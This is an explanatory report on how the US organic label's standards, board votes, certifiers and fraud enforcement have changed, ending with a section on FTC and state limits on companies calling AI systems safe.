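Katherine DiMatteo, who ran the Organic Trade Association, said the aim was only to restore the pre-lawsuit standards. Kelly Shea of White Wave Foods, whose parent company owned the Horizon Organic dairy brand, said the company would make its products exactly as before. Opponents such as Consumers Union and the Center for Food Safety thought the new wording would let in many more synthetic substances. They and their allies generated more than 300,000 messages to Congress, according to New Hope Network's *Congress acts to amend organic foods law* (2008).

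Whether the amendment diluted the standard depends on the baseline. It widened an exception in the law that Congress passed in 1990, but processors had been using these substances under the federal label since 2002, so the products on sale did not change. Few shoppers would have known that the Act forbade the practice, and the board kept its veto over new synthetic substances.

The complaint about how Congress made the change is harder to answer. Senator Tom Harkin, whom Jones quotes, objected that Congress had acted "behind closed doors, without a single vote or debate". Senator Patrick Leahy, who had written the organic law, would have preferred a compromise among organic groups. Even California Certified Organic Farmers, a certifier that expected the change to help its clients, complained that it had no chance to comment first. The Organic Trade Association replied that members of both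 parties had signed the final bill. That is a fair answer to a charge of partisanship, but the court's timetable left Congress more than a year and a half to hold a hearing.

Harvey went back to court and argued that the amendment had failed. He said Congress had allowed synthetic "ingredients" but not "processing aids", which processors remove from the food or leave only in tiny amounts. He also argued that Congress had deleted the clause on processing and so accidentally left no way to put any processing substance on the list. In *Harvey v. Johanns* (2007), the First Circuit called his point about ingredients "too clever by half" and held that Congress had obviously meant to rescue the 38 substances.

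His court victory over non-organic farm ingredients survived, and it made the National List longer. Companies now had to get each ingredient listed by name, and in June 2007 USDA added 38 to the original five, including hops and sausage casings. Listed ingredients also undergo sunset review, where anyone can argue for their removal. Hops came off at the start of 2013, after growers had begun to supply organic ones. The number of entries is a poor measure of dilution, because the list grew in 2007 after the court closed a loophole that would have allowed any number of unlisted ingredients.

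### How the 2013 voting change works

Until September 2013, a substance passed its five-yearly sunset review only if two-thirds of the board's votes were for keeping it on the National List. USDA then changed the rule, and the board now needs two-thirds of its votes to recommend removing a substance.

Suppose all 15 members vote, nine to keep a synthetic substance and six to drop it. A two-thirds majority is 10 votes. The old procedure required that majority to renew a substance, so this one would have lapsed. The new procedure requires it to remove a substance, so this one stays. The change reverses the result whenever six to nine of the 15 members want to keep the substance.

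| Votes to keep | Votes to drop | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 0 to 5 | Stays | Stays |
| 6 to 9 | 6 to 9 | Lapses | Stays |
| 0 to 5 | 10 to 15 | Lapses | Board recommends removal |

USDA announced the change in a notice, without first asking for comments. Critics object that Congress meant exemptions for synthetic substances to be temporary. They argue that an exemption should lapse unless most of the board still thinks farmers need the substance, and that doubts from six of the 15 members are enough to show the case is weak. Leahy and Representative Peter DeFazio, who had sponsored OFPA in the House, told USDA in 2014 that the change went against the Act.

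Defenders of the new procedure can answer that OFPA requires a two-thirds vote to pass a motion but does not specify whether the motion should be to keep a substance or to remove it. Farmers and food companies also rely on the list when they plan. Under the old procedure, six members could remove a material that the other nine thought necessary.

The change also protects the list's prohibitions, a point critics rarely mention. USDA's *Tentative Fall 2026 Meeting Agenda* (2026) scheduled a sunset vote on rotenone, a natural pesticide that organic farmers may not use. Under the old procedure, six members could have let that ban lapse, but now ten would have to vote to remove it. Exemptions for synthetic substances far outnumber bans on natural ones, though, so on balance the change favours a looser standard. The dispute about what OFPA required lost most of its practical importance in 2018,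 when Congress applied the two-thirds rule to any motion to amend the National List.

### Carrageenan

Carrageenan, a thickener from red algae, keeps chocolate milk from separating. When the National Organic Standards Board voted in 2012 to keep it on the list of substances allowed in organic food, the Cornucopia Institute complained to USDA's inspector general about conflicts of interest. Wendy Fulwider, a board member, worked full time for the dairy cooperative Organic Valley, which used carrageenan in several products. Organic Valley's chief executive had phoned board members to ask for their votes. Fulwider had disclosed her conflict, but Cornucopia thought that members with conflicts should not have voted, according to Common Dreams (2012).

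In November 2016, the board changed its mind and voted 10 to 3, with one abstention, to take carrageenan off the list (Food Safety News, *Board nixes use of carrageenan in organic food production*, 2016). That majority was large enough even under the new procedure, but USDA renewed the listing in 2018, saying that processors still had no natural substitute that worked in all the same products.

USDA probably acted within the law, since the board's veto covers only synthetic substances and carrageenan is listed as non-synthetic. Still, 10 board members had judged that organic food could do without carrageenan, and USDA staff preferred the food companies' account of their needs.

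Critics also think that carrageenan is dangerous. Marchetti (2026), in *Action Alert*, writes for Cornucopia that thousands of studies link it to inflammation. Readers can infer little from that count about the quality of the studies or the amounts people eat. According to the Cornucopia Institute's *Recap of the Spring 2026 National Organic Standards Board Meeting* (2026), a newer technical review requested by the board did raise concerns about inflammation and ulcers in the gut, and it described what happens to carrageenan during digestion as unknown. USDA scheduled another vote on carrageenan for the board's fall 2026 meeting.

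### Crops without soil

Hydroponic growers raise plants in water with dissolved nutrients instead of soil. The board recommended in 2010 that USDA not certify such crops as organic, but the department never wrote a rule on the subject. Some certifiers approved hydroponic farms and others refused. In 2016 the board voted 10 to 4 to send the question back to a subcommittee. In November 2017 a motion to prohibit hydroponics failed by a vote of 8 to 7.

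In 2017, the board declined to recommend a ban on hydroponics, a motion that needed 10 votes to pass. USDA had no rule against hydroponics, so growers could continue. Morath describes the vote as an approval of hydroponics, which is not strictly accurate.

The Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, petitioned USDA in 2019 to stop allowing hydroponic crops to be certified as organic. USDA refused, and the group sued in 2020 with several farms. One of them, Swanton Berry Farm, said that hydroponic strawberries were selling as organic at prices soil farmers could not match. The plaintiffs relied on the Organic Foods Production Act (OFPA), which requires a farm's organic plan to foster soil fertility. USDA answered that this requirement applies only to farms that use soil. A federal trial court in California accepted that reading in March 2021, and an appeals court upheld the decision in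 September 2022.

Hydroponic growers have a reasonable case for using the organic label, since they can follow every rule on pesticides and fertilisers, use less land and grow food close to cities. But USDA's definition of organic production includes practices that "foster cycling of resources, promote ecological balance, and conserve biodiversity", and a greenhouse full of plastic pots seems to do little of that. Canada does not let growers label hydroponic crops as organic.

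Morath calls the result "quasi-greenwashing", meaning that a seller obeys the rules but profits from buyers' misunderstanding of them. The evidence for this misunderstanding is limited. Morath cites a 2019 study in which 49 per cent of participants were slightly or not at all familiar with hydroponics. Most participants given no extra information neither agreed nor disagreed that hydroponic produce should qualify as organic. People with no opinion are not obviously being deceived, but some of them will feel deceived if they later learn that their organic tomatoes were grown without soil.

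Driscoll's has 64 per cent of the American organic berry market, according to Morath. Many farmers who use soil accuse the company of growing hydroponically. It denies this, though it does grow berries in containers. The label does not show which crops were grown in soil.

### Cows and hens

USDA has tightened its livestock rules several times. The first organic standard required outdoor access for animals, with little detail on how much. Under the 2010 pasture rule, organic cattle and sheep must graze throughout the local grazing season, for at least 120 days a year, and must get an average of 30 per cent of their feed from pasture during that season.

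A cow can meet the grazing minimum by getting about 10 per cent of her yearly feed from pasture. If she eats the same amount every day and grazes for the shortest permitted season, 120 days, then 30 per cent of that season's feed is 36 days' worth. The farmer can give her the rest of the year's feed as organic hay and grain. This helps explain how very large dairies can qualify. Morath reports that the six organic dairies in Texas produce more milk than the roughly 450 in Wisconsin. In 2021, Horizon Organic announced that it would end its contracts with 89 small dairies in the Northeast. Its owner, Danone, cited rising costs.

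None of this proves that the large dairies break the rules, or even that their cows live worse than cows on small farms. Critics have a stronger complaint about the pictures of grassy fields on milk cartons, since many buyers will assume the cows spend most of their time in such fields.

In 2022 USDA tightened the rule on where organic dairy cows come from. OFPA allows milk to be sold as organic if the cow has spent a year under organic management, which USDA meant to help farmers convert an existing herd. Some farms instead kept raising calves conventionally, which is cheaper, and switching them to organic management a year before milking. The new rule limits a farm to a single conversion, after which its dairy animals must be under organic management from the last third of their mother's pregnancy.

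Rules on animal welfare took much longer. Some egg producers had met the outdoor access requirement with enclosed porches, so their hens never touched the ground. In 2016, USDA proposed a rule that set minimum indoor and outdoor space, banned practices such as debeaking hens and docking cows' tails, and required group housing for most pigs. It finished the rule in January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration.

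The Trump administration withdrew the organic animal welfare rule in March 2018. Officials now argued that the Organic Foods Production Act gave USDA no power to regulate animal welfare beyond health care, and that the earlier analysis had overstated the rule's benefits. Large egg producers had objected to the cost of extra land and to the risk that hens outdoors would catch diseases from wild birds. But nearly all of the roughly 72,000 comments on the withdrawal opposed it, and the Organic Trade Association sued USDA to save the rule. The association had defended synthetic ingredients in 2005, but this time it backed the stricter standard. Many of its members had already invested in better housing and did not want to compete with farms that had not.

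USDA proposed a nearly identical rule in 2022 and completed it in November 2023. Enclosed porches no longer count as outdoors, but existing poultry farms have until 2029, 12 years after USDA finished the first rule, to meet the outdoor space requirements.

### Farmers add their own labels

Some farmers responded to these disputes by creating labels that add requirements to the federal one. A group of them founded the Real Organic Project in 2018, soon after the hydroponics vote. Its farms must hold USDA certification and must also grow their crops in soil and raise their animals on pasture. Regenerative Organic Certified, which the Rodale Institute launched with the companies Patagonia and Dr. Bronner's, also starts from USDA certification and adds requirements on soil health, animal welfare and the treatment of workers.

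Both labels depend on the federal one, which saves their founders from checking pesticide use themselves. Morath notes that the critics do not want to abolish the USDA programme, because they consider conventional farming much worse. An add-on label lets them keep the federal minimum and compete on stricter standards.

The drawback of extra labels is that shoppers have more to read. Simple Mills recently launched baking mixes that are USDA organic and Regenerative Organic Certified, and that carry two more marks for avoiding genetic engineering and ultra-processing. Farms that use synthetic pesticides can also use the word "regenerative" on its own, since no federal law restricts it. *What's holding organic back?* (Crawford, 2026) lists competition from regenerative claims among the organic industry's worries, along with questions about the integrity of its own certification.

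Annual organic sales reached an estimated $76 billion in 2025, so the disputes have not driven most customers away. Sales are weaker evidence that the label has kept its meaning, because buyers cannot check for themselves whether food meets the standard and would probably keep buying for some time after the standard had weakened.

### Empty seats

The board that oversees the National List could not meet as planned in November 2025 because a federal government shutdown had put the programme's staff on forced leave. It held a shorter online meeting in January 2026 instead, without spoken public comments, according to the Organic Trade Association's *Rescheduled Virtual Fall 2025 National Organic Standards Board Meeting Report* (2026). The programme had also lost about a third of its staff.

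Five members' terms ended that month and USDA did not replace them. Organic Insider's *The NOSB Is Short Five Seats, Leaving the Organic Industry Exposed* (2026) reports that USDA had never before failed to fill regular vacancies on the board. The empty seats belonged to two farmers, two representatives of public or consumer interest groups, and the board's only certifier. Jennifer Tucker, who runs the National Organic Program, said the remaining 10 members were enough for a quorum. Mark Kastel of the watchdog group OrganicEye replied that opponents could challenge the board's decisions in court, because under OFPA the board "shall be composed of 15 members".

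With 10 members voting, a motion needs seven votes, so any four members can block it. The three environmental experts and the one remaining consumer representative could still stop a new synthetic substance, but only if all four agreed. On a full board, those two groups have six seats and also need every one of their votes to block a motion. The vacancies left the balance between business and its critics roughly unchanged but halved the number of farmers.

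USDA filled the seats on August 17, 2026. One of the two consumer seats went to Jed Murray, director of government relations for the Texas International Produce Association, and the other to Bradley Heins, a professor of organic dairy management. Murray's job is to represent produce companies to the government. Both men know farming well, and the National Organic Coalition's *NOC Welcomes Five New Members to the National Organic Standards Board* praised the new members' expertise. If either of them votes with the industry on a synthetic substance, the environmental and consumer seats can no longer block it without votes from other members. The third consumer seat, held by Allison Johnson of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, becomes vacant in January 2027.

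Complaints about appointments are much older. Morath quotes Francis Thicke, a farmer and former board member, who described industry's influence on the board as "outsized and growing". In April 2021, 43 current and former members wrote to the Secretary of Agriculture that erosion of the standards was undermining public confidence.

USDA can make a standard uncertain without repealing it. In May 2025 it proposed to rescind new rules for organic mushrooms and pet food that it had finalized months earlier. By the following summer it had neither rescinded the rules nor dropped the proposal. Producers must comply by March 2027 unless the administration acts, so mushroom growers have to decide whether to spend money complying with a rule that may be rescinded.

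### Which legal routes loosened the standard?

The disputed changes took six legal routes.

| Legal route | Changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule with public comment | 1997 draft; pasture (2010); origin of livestock (2022); animal welfare (2017, 2018, 2023) | USDA dropped the loose draft and tightened the livestock rules, but delayed the welfare rule for years |
| Rider on a spending bill | Non-organic feed (2003); synthetic substances in processing (2005) | Both loosened the law, and Congress soon repealed the feed rider |
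| Notice without prior comment | Sunset votes (2013) | Entries became harder to remove, and Congress confirmed the voting rule in 2018 |
| Renewal against the board's vote | Carrageenan (2018) | An existing exception stayed |
| Refusal to write a rule | Hydroponics | Growers may use the label without soil |
| Lawsuit | *Harvey* (2005, 2007); hydroponics (2021, 2022) | Harvey closed one loophole for good, Congress reversed his largest win, and the hydroponics plaintiffs lost |

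The standard has become looser in some ways and stricter in others. The clearest dilution has come from exceptions, which Congress widened in 2005 and USDA made harder to remove in 2013. For people who think organic farming means caring for soil, allowing hydroponics is a more serious loss than either change. The livestock rules are stricter than they were in 2002.

Most of the lasting changes that critics call dilution happened without the public first having a formal chance to object. Congress passed the 2005 rider without a hearing, USDA changed the sunset vote by notice, and hydroponic farms gained the label because USDA never wrote a rule about them. Public comment is only a partial safeguard because officials have to consider comments but don't have to follow them. In 2018, for example, USDA withdrew the animal welfare rule although almost everyone who commented opposed the withdrawal.

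Lawsuits worked best where OFPA was specific. Harvey won when he could cite a ban on "any synthetic ingredient" or a 12-month period. The hydroponics plaintiffs could cite only a general duty to foster soil fertility, and the courts let USDA decide what that duty required.

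## Do organic certifiers catch cheating, and does it matter who pays them?

Organic certifiers catch some cheats, but the seller behind the largest known organic fraud in the United States had certified fields and continued the fraud for seven years. Failures like this make the label less reliable even when the standard stays the same. Certifiers may miss cheating because they can't detect it, or because they are reluctant to look closely at the farms that pay them. Better records and tests would make cheating easier to detect but would do little to reduce that reluctance.

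### The yearly visit

An inspector usually comes once a year, by appointment, when there are crops or animals to see and someone who knows the business is there. The eCFR's *Subpart E—Certification* requires the inspector to compare the organic plan with what the farm does and to check for prohibited substances. The inspector may also look at any non-organic fields and buildings. Plans have been hard to compare because certifiers used different and sometimes outdated forms. USDA published a common template in July 2026 and encouraged certifiers to adopt it, according to the River Cities' Reader's *Streamlining Organic Certification* (2026).

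The most useful check on fraud is the mass balance, which compares what a business grew or bought with what it sold, used or stored. Suppose a farm harvests 120 bushels an acre from 1,000 certified acres of corn, or 120,000 bushels in all. If its invoices show 200,000 bushels sold as organic, the farmer has to explain where the other 80,000 came from. The inspector also traces products in the records from purchase or harvest to sale, and must be able to follow purchased goods back to the last certified business.

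Because yields vary, a farmer can sell some conventional corn as organic without exceeding what the certifier thinks the land could produce. If the certifier would believe 140 bushels an acre in a good year, a farmer who harvested 120 can buy another 20 bushels of conventional corn for each acre and sell it as organic. The check also doesn't catch a farmer who secretly sprays certified fields, because all the corn does come from those fields. And it works only if the farmer shows the inspector all the invoices.

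Farm workers would often know who sprayed a field, but the organic rules only require inspectors to interview a representative of the business. Some labels for fair working conditions rely more on workers. *Are Fair Labor Labels Trustworthy?* (Starobin, Agyekumhene and Scott, 2025) reports that in the Fair Food Program, which Florida farmworkers founded, auditors interview at least half of a farm's workforce and workers can call investigators at any hour. A hotline might bring in fewer reports about herbicide, because workers have less of a personal stake in reporting it than in reporting bad working conditions.

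Certifiers visit only some of the growers in a certified producer group, whose members sell through one organisation. The group inspects its own members every year. The certifier must visit at least 2 per cent of them or 1.4 times the square root of their number, whichever is higher, and every member it considers high-risk. In a group of 1,000 growers, that means at least 45 visits. In any given year, then, the only inspector most members see works for the organisation that sells their crop.

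### What a residue test can prove

Certifiers must test samples from at least 5 per cent of the businesses they certify each year, according to the Organic Trade Association's *Just the Facts, Please* (2021). If they tested only 5 per cent, chosen at random, a farm would have about a 70 per cent chance of going seven years without a test. Certifiers can raise their chances of catching cheating by testing businesses they suspect.

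A product with pesticide residue above the 5 per cent limit loses the organic label, but a clean sample does not prove that a crop is organic. Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, for example, leaves no pesticide in the grain. The journalist Bart Pfankuch points out that organic and conventional products look the same at the point of sale, and the organic version of a grain can cost two or three times as much.

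In a 2021 New Yorker article on organic fraud, Ian Parker argued that the real difference between a ton of organic soybeans and a ton of conventional ones is the story a seller can tell about them. The Organic Trade Association replied that tests had exposed fraud in several of Parker's own examples. It added that no single test could verify everything the label covers, which includes soil quality, biodiversity and animal welfare. That is a fair defence of labelling how food is produced, but the association largely conceded Parker's point about the beans. A buyer with two identical piles of soybeans has to rely on the paperwork, which a seller can forge.

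### Frauds in the grain trade

Randy Constant, a farmer in Missouri, sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain between 2010 and 2017, much of it through his own brokerage in Iowa. Over 90 per cent of the grain was falsely marketed as organic, according to *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, 2019). Constant admitted that the scheme involved at least $142 million in sales. In 2016 his sales equalled about 7 per cent of comparable organic corn grown in the United States and 8 per cent of organic soybeans.

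He told customers that the grain came from his certified fields in Nebraska and Missouri, but he bought conventional grain from other growers, sprayed certified fields with unauthorised chemicals, and mixed organic grain with conventional grain. A strict mass balance could have exposed the bought-in grain, but not the spraying. Most of the grain became feed for chickens and cattle, so livestock farmers unknowingly sold meat that did not meet the organic standard.

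Accounts differ on who caught Constant. Mark Kastel said the fraud ended only when buyers found that the grain tested positive for genetic engineering, according to RallyPoint's *Missouri farmer pleads guilty to $140 million organic grain fraud scheme*. The trade publication The Organic & Non-GMO Report says it was the first to expose him (Roseboro (2021), in *New Yorker magazine article cites The Organic & Non-GMO Report*). Prosecutors thanked USDA's inspector general, the FBI and the Agricultural Marketing Service, but did not credit a certifier. A judge sentenced Constant to more than 10 years in prison.

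In 2017 investigators found that sellers had passed off three shiploads of imported corn and soybeans as organic. Each weighed between 36 and 46 million pounds. According to the Agricultural Marketing Service, the grain came from uncertified producers around the Black Sea, who had sold it at conventional prices. One load of soybeans had also been fumigated with aluminium phosphide, which the organic rules forbid. By the time the fraud was discovered, about 21 million pounds of those soybeans had been distributed, mainly to organic farmers as feed.

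The Washington Post made this trade public in May 2017, when it reported on sales by Hakan Organics, a Dubai company that shipped grain through Turkey, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Turkish businesspeople indicted in multi-million-dollar fraud scheme*. Prosecutors later charged Hakan Organics, a related company and three people in Turkey with committing fraud and smuggling between November 2015 and May 2017. These are allegations, which the defendants may contest in court.

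The prices in the indictment show the incentive for fraud. The defendants allegedly bought soybeans in Ukraine for $423 a metric ton and sold them in Baltimore as organic for $614 a ton, or over $4.9 million in total (U.S. Department of Justice's *Multinational Corporation and Several Individuals Charged with Multimillion-Dollar Organic Grain Fraud Scheme*). At those prices, the false label added about $1.5 million to the value of one consignment. Modern Farmer reports that the maximum civil penalty for a violation at the time was $11,000. It quotes a grain marketer, Bobbe, as saying that the chance of getting caught with a shipload of fake organic grain was "next to nil".

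The Ukrainian soybeans were not genetically engineered, so the test that reportedly caught Constant would have found nothing wrong with them.

| Seller | Sales involved | What the seller did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | At least $142 million, 2010–2017 | Bought conventional grain, sprayed certified fields and mixed grain | 122 months in prison |
| South Dakota seller | $71 million, 2012–2018 | Sold conventional grain and oilseeds as organic | 51 months in prison |
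| Minnesota farmer | More than $46 million | Used synthetic fertiliser and pesticide, and resold conventional grain | Indicted in 2022 |
| Hakan companies (alleged) | More than $24.9 million in four consignments, 2015–2017 | Relabelled imported grain | Charged |

In the South Dakota case, USDA revoked the organic certifications, but the people responsible set up new brokerage firms and carried on. Brokers did not need certification then, so USDA had no power to oversee them.

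These cases are weak evidence of how common fraud is, because they include only people whom investigators caught. Even if Constant was an exception, as the Organic Trade Association says, he accounted for 7 or 8 per cent of a national crop, so his fraud affected a great many shoppers.

### Certificates that nobody checked

USDA's inspector general, the department's internal auditor, examined organic imports in 2017. The auditors visited seven American ports and found that USDA could not give reasonable assurance that anyone was checking organic documents there (USDA Office of Inspector General, *National Organic Program International Trade Arrangements and Agreements*). Since 2012, USDA had required import certificates for goods from countries whose organic standards it accepts as equivalent to its own. But it had not formally asked customs officers to help review the certificates, and customs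 officials said they had little capacity and no authority to do so.

Pest treatment at the ports could also make organic food non-organic. When inspectors found pests in a shipment, the owner could send it back, destroy it or have it treated. Organic goods got the same treatments as conventional ones, some of which used substances that the organic rules prohibit, and USDA had no system to ensure that owners stopped calling the goods organic afterward.

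Trade data could not fill the gap because only 40 of more than 21,800 tariff codes for imported goods were for organic products, so most organic imports were recorded under the same codes as ordinary food. USDA agreed with all nine of the auditors' recommendations. The audit examined the department's controls and did not measure how much imported food was falsely labeled organic, but it helps explain how whole shiploads of it could enter the country.

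### The 2023 enforcement rule

USDA published its Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule in January 2023, and businesses had to comply from March 19, 2024. The rule mainly targeted the middle of the supply chain. The Agricultural Marketing Service gives the example of organic eggs. Corn for the hens' feed can pass from a certified farm through a local grain elevator, a commodity trader, a hired warehouse, a broker and several barges and trucks before it reaches a certified grain supplier, who may mix it with imported corn. Before the rule, few of the businesses in between needed certification.

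Brokers, traders, importers and exporters now generally need organic certification, even if they never handle the grain. The 2023 rule exempts most shops, the smallest sellers, and warehouses that only store sealed packages (Federal Register, 2023). Truck and rail carriers don't need certification either, because the Organic Foods Production Act (OFPA) gives USDA no authority over transport. By 2023, the maximum civil penalty had risen to $20,130 per violation, which is still small compared with the profit on a shipload of soybeans.

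The requirement for import certificates now covers every country, including those that were previously exempt. Certified businesses must have a fraud prevention plan, and shipping containers must carry information linking them to the records. Certifiers must share information with one another, meet minimum standards for training inspectors, and carry out mass balances and tracing at every yearly inspection. In 2021 the trade association said that inspectors should already be doing both, but conceded that matching sales to acreage was a weak point.

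Certifiers must also visit at least 5 per cent of their clients without warning each year, and may not certify a business in a place where surprise visits are impossible. They need not choose these clients at random. The Texas Department of Agriculture's *Unannounced organic inspections* lists complaints and past violations among its reasons for a surprise visit. It also lists farms that handle organic and non-organic versions of crops that look alike, since these farms could easily mix the two.

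The Agricultural Marketing Service argues that the rule would have stopped the big frauds earlier. The argument is most convincing for the South Dakota case, because the new brokerages would have needed certificates. It is less convincing for a farmer who sprays certified fields at night, because the rule gives inspectors better records of where grain has been but no new way to tell what happened in the field.

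### What the tighter checks have found

USDA had begun checking Black Sea grain more strictly in 2018 and 2019, before the rule. Its staff compared the yields that farms reported with what their land could plausibly produce. At least 180 businesses, or 60 per cent of those certified in the region, lost their certification. The region's share of organic grain and oilseed imports, by value, fell from 49 per cent in 2016 to 21 per cent in 2018.

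Some of the businesses may have left for other reasons, such as the cost of extra scrutiny. The Cornucopia Institute reports that several gave up their certification after authorities rejected a cargo from the ship Mountpark. It had also found that Turkey, Russia, Moldova and Kazakhstan had too little organic acreage to account for the quantities reaching the United States. Anyone with public data could have done this country-level mass balance. Certifiers had approved all 180 businesses, so the figures suggest that local inspection had failed on a large scale.

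From January to June 2026, USDA and customs officers blocked more than 417 metric tons of imports worth over $8.3 million, including soybean meal, flour, mangoes, herbs and spices. They diverted another 62 tons, worth about $37,000. The figures come from a USDA newsletter reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror's *Organic Insider* (2026). USDA now receives more than 3,500 import certificates a week and compares them with customs data. More than 200 organic tariff codes make it easier to spot an unusually large shipment or one from a country that rarely exports organic food.

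The blocked goods were worth almost $20,000 a ton on average, so most of the value probably came from expensive goods such as spices. By weight, they came to less than 3 per cent of a single soybean shipment in the Hakan indictment. The new system may have scared off the big grain frauds, or it may be missing them. We can't tell which from USDA's count of what it stopped without an estimate of what got through.

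Better evidence comes from checks on goods that were not already under suspicion. The United States imported $552 million of organic beef from Uruguay in 2025, and USDA sent staff to inspect farms and slaughterhouses there. They found some weaknesses in tracking but no major violations, and concluded that Uruguay had enough organic cattle to supply that much beef.

### Paid by the farms they inspect

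Certified businesses pay their certifier a fee every year, which OFPA's conflict-of-interest rules allow. MPR News' *Can you trust that organic label on imported food?* (2014) notes that certifiers also answer to USDA, which audits their work. The Organic Trade Association argues that losing one client matters little to a certifier, while a reputation for false approvals would put it out of business.

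That argument works only if false approvals are discovered. Shoppers cannot detect them, and farms choose their own certifier. An honest farm has good reason to prefer a strict certifier, because fraud lowers the price of its crops, but a dishonest farm will look for a lenient one and may be willing to pay more.

The best evidence that payment can corrupt auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues divided 473 plants at random between this system and a new one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

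Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked in both systems were more truthful in the new one, so differences in honesty between auditors do not fully explain the improvement.

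The experiment changed several things at once, so its results cannot separate the effect of the central fund from that of the rechecks. The auditors' task also differed from an organic inspector's, because they could measure the pollution and then write down a false number, while an organic inspector may never see the violation. Paying Constant's inspector from a central fund would not have revealed which grain Constant had bought from his neighbours. Rechecks would be easier to adopt, since USDA could send a second inspector or laboratory to a random sample of farms and compare the results with the certifier's.

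Audits of factory working conditions provide evidence from many more inspections. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also reported fewer when they had visited that factory before and when they had less training.

Who paid for each of these audits was not random. A customer may pay for an audit because it already suspects the factory, and such factories would have more violations whoever paid. The study also counted only the violations that auditors reported, with no independent measure of the true number. The results on training and repeat visits may matter more for organic food, because USDA can require better training and certifiers can rotate inspectors without changing who pays. Having the customer pay is harder to arrange,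 because the final customers are millions of shoppers. But large buyers of feed could do it, and buyers apparently caught Constant through their own tests.

A seal can even attract dishonest sellers. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, and in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared certified sites with others, using ratings from a service that tested for problems such as spyware and spam. The service rated 5.4 per cent of the certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the other sites. Dishonest sites had more to gain from looking trustworthy, and TRUSTe's checks were too weak to keep them out. The FTC later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised.

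Edelman's result does not show that the fee was to blame, because the Better Business Bureau also charged websites for a seal, and its certified sites were slightly more trustworthy than average. TRUSTe's seal was also different from organic certification. It was about privacy policies, so a site could meet its criteria and still send spam, whereas organic certifiers have to inspect each farm in person every year and risk losing their accreditation. But like TRUSTe's seal, the organic label attracts cheats, because a conventional grain dealer gains more from a false organic certificate than an organic farmer gains from a true one.

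There is much less evidence on organic certifiers themselves. The Wall Street Journal reviewed USDA's records on 81 certifiers and reported that 38 had failed at least once to uphold basic standards (*Organic-Farming Boom Stretches Certification System*, 2014). Lapses were common, but without a comparison group of certifiers paid another way, the review cannot show that fees caused them.

State certifiers offer a partial comparison, because a government department has less reason to fear losing a client. Mark Haines, an Iowa grain seller, was certified by Iowa's agriculture department and still hid his violations, chiefly the use of prohibited treated seed. He sold the grain for over $6.5 million and received 33 months in prison, according to *Sigourney Man Sentenced for Mail Fraud and Defrauding IRS* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa). His case shows that a certifier without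 a profit motive can be fooled, though one case is not enough to compare state certifiers with private ones. In most of the organic frauds, the certifier appears to have been fooled rather than bribed or deliberately lenient. For organic food, the argument for better evidence is therefore stronger than the argument for changing who pays certifiers, though the experiment in Gujarat is a good reason to test both.

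### Changing certifiers

Farms can choose among dozens of certifiers, and the choice can affect whether they get certified, as when certifiers split over hydroponic crops. USDA's regulations make it harder to hide a failed inspection by changing certifiers. An applicant must name every certifier it has applied to before, report the results, and hand over any notice of violations with proof that it has corrected them. But the new certifier depends on the applicant to disclose this, unless the certifiers share information. An applicant who expects to fail can also withdraw before the certifier issues a notice. The certifier then cannot issue one, so the next certifier learns of the earlier application but gets no official list of what was wrong.

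## What limits who may call an AI system safe today?

No federal statute reserves "safe AI" or any similar phrase, nor do the main state AI safety laws. A company can call its model safe without meeting a standard, hiring an auditor or asking anyone's permission. It breaks the law only if the claim is deceptive or violates one of a few narrower bans.

Legislators have already reserved other words used to describe AI systems. California's AB 489, a 2025 law, forbids AI developers to use titles or phrases implying that a system's advice comes from a licensed health professional. The law could rely on an existing definition because California already licensed doctors and nurses. Nobody licenses safe AI systems, so legislators would have to define "safe" before they could reserve it.

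### Deceptive claims

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. Advertisers also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. State consumer protection laws contain similar rules, which state attorneys general enforce.

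The FTC has applied these rules to several AI companies. In November 2024 it alleged that Evolv Technologies had falsely advertised that its AI-powered scanners could detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. Many of Evolv's customers were schools, and the FTC said one school's scanner had missed a seven-inch knife, which a student then used in a stabbing. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about its scanners and let some schools cancel their contracts.

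A week later the FTC accused IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no racial or gender bias. The FTC also said the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions of faces it advertised. In April 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. Independent testing had put the tool's accuracy on general text at 53 per cent, barely better than guessing.

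All three companies settled. In each case the FTC could compare the claim with a measurement, because a scanner either detects a knife or misses it. A broad safety claim is harder to test. When the toy maker Miko promises "kid-safe AI your family can trust", parents might take this to mean that the robot avoids sexual topics, protects their data or does not make a child emotionally dependent on it. The FTC would have to establish how parents understood the phrase before it could show that it was misleading. Companies may also use puffery, praise too vague for a reasonable customer to rely on.

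Specific claims are easier to challenge. A single unsafe conversation would contradict Miko's other promise, "No unsafe conversations". Anthropic limited its "safest model yet" claim to reckless actions that are hard to reverse, so the FTC could ask whether the company's internal audit supported that narrower claim. Developers therefore have an incentive to stay vague, because explaining what they mean by "safe" carries a greater legal risk than only using the word.

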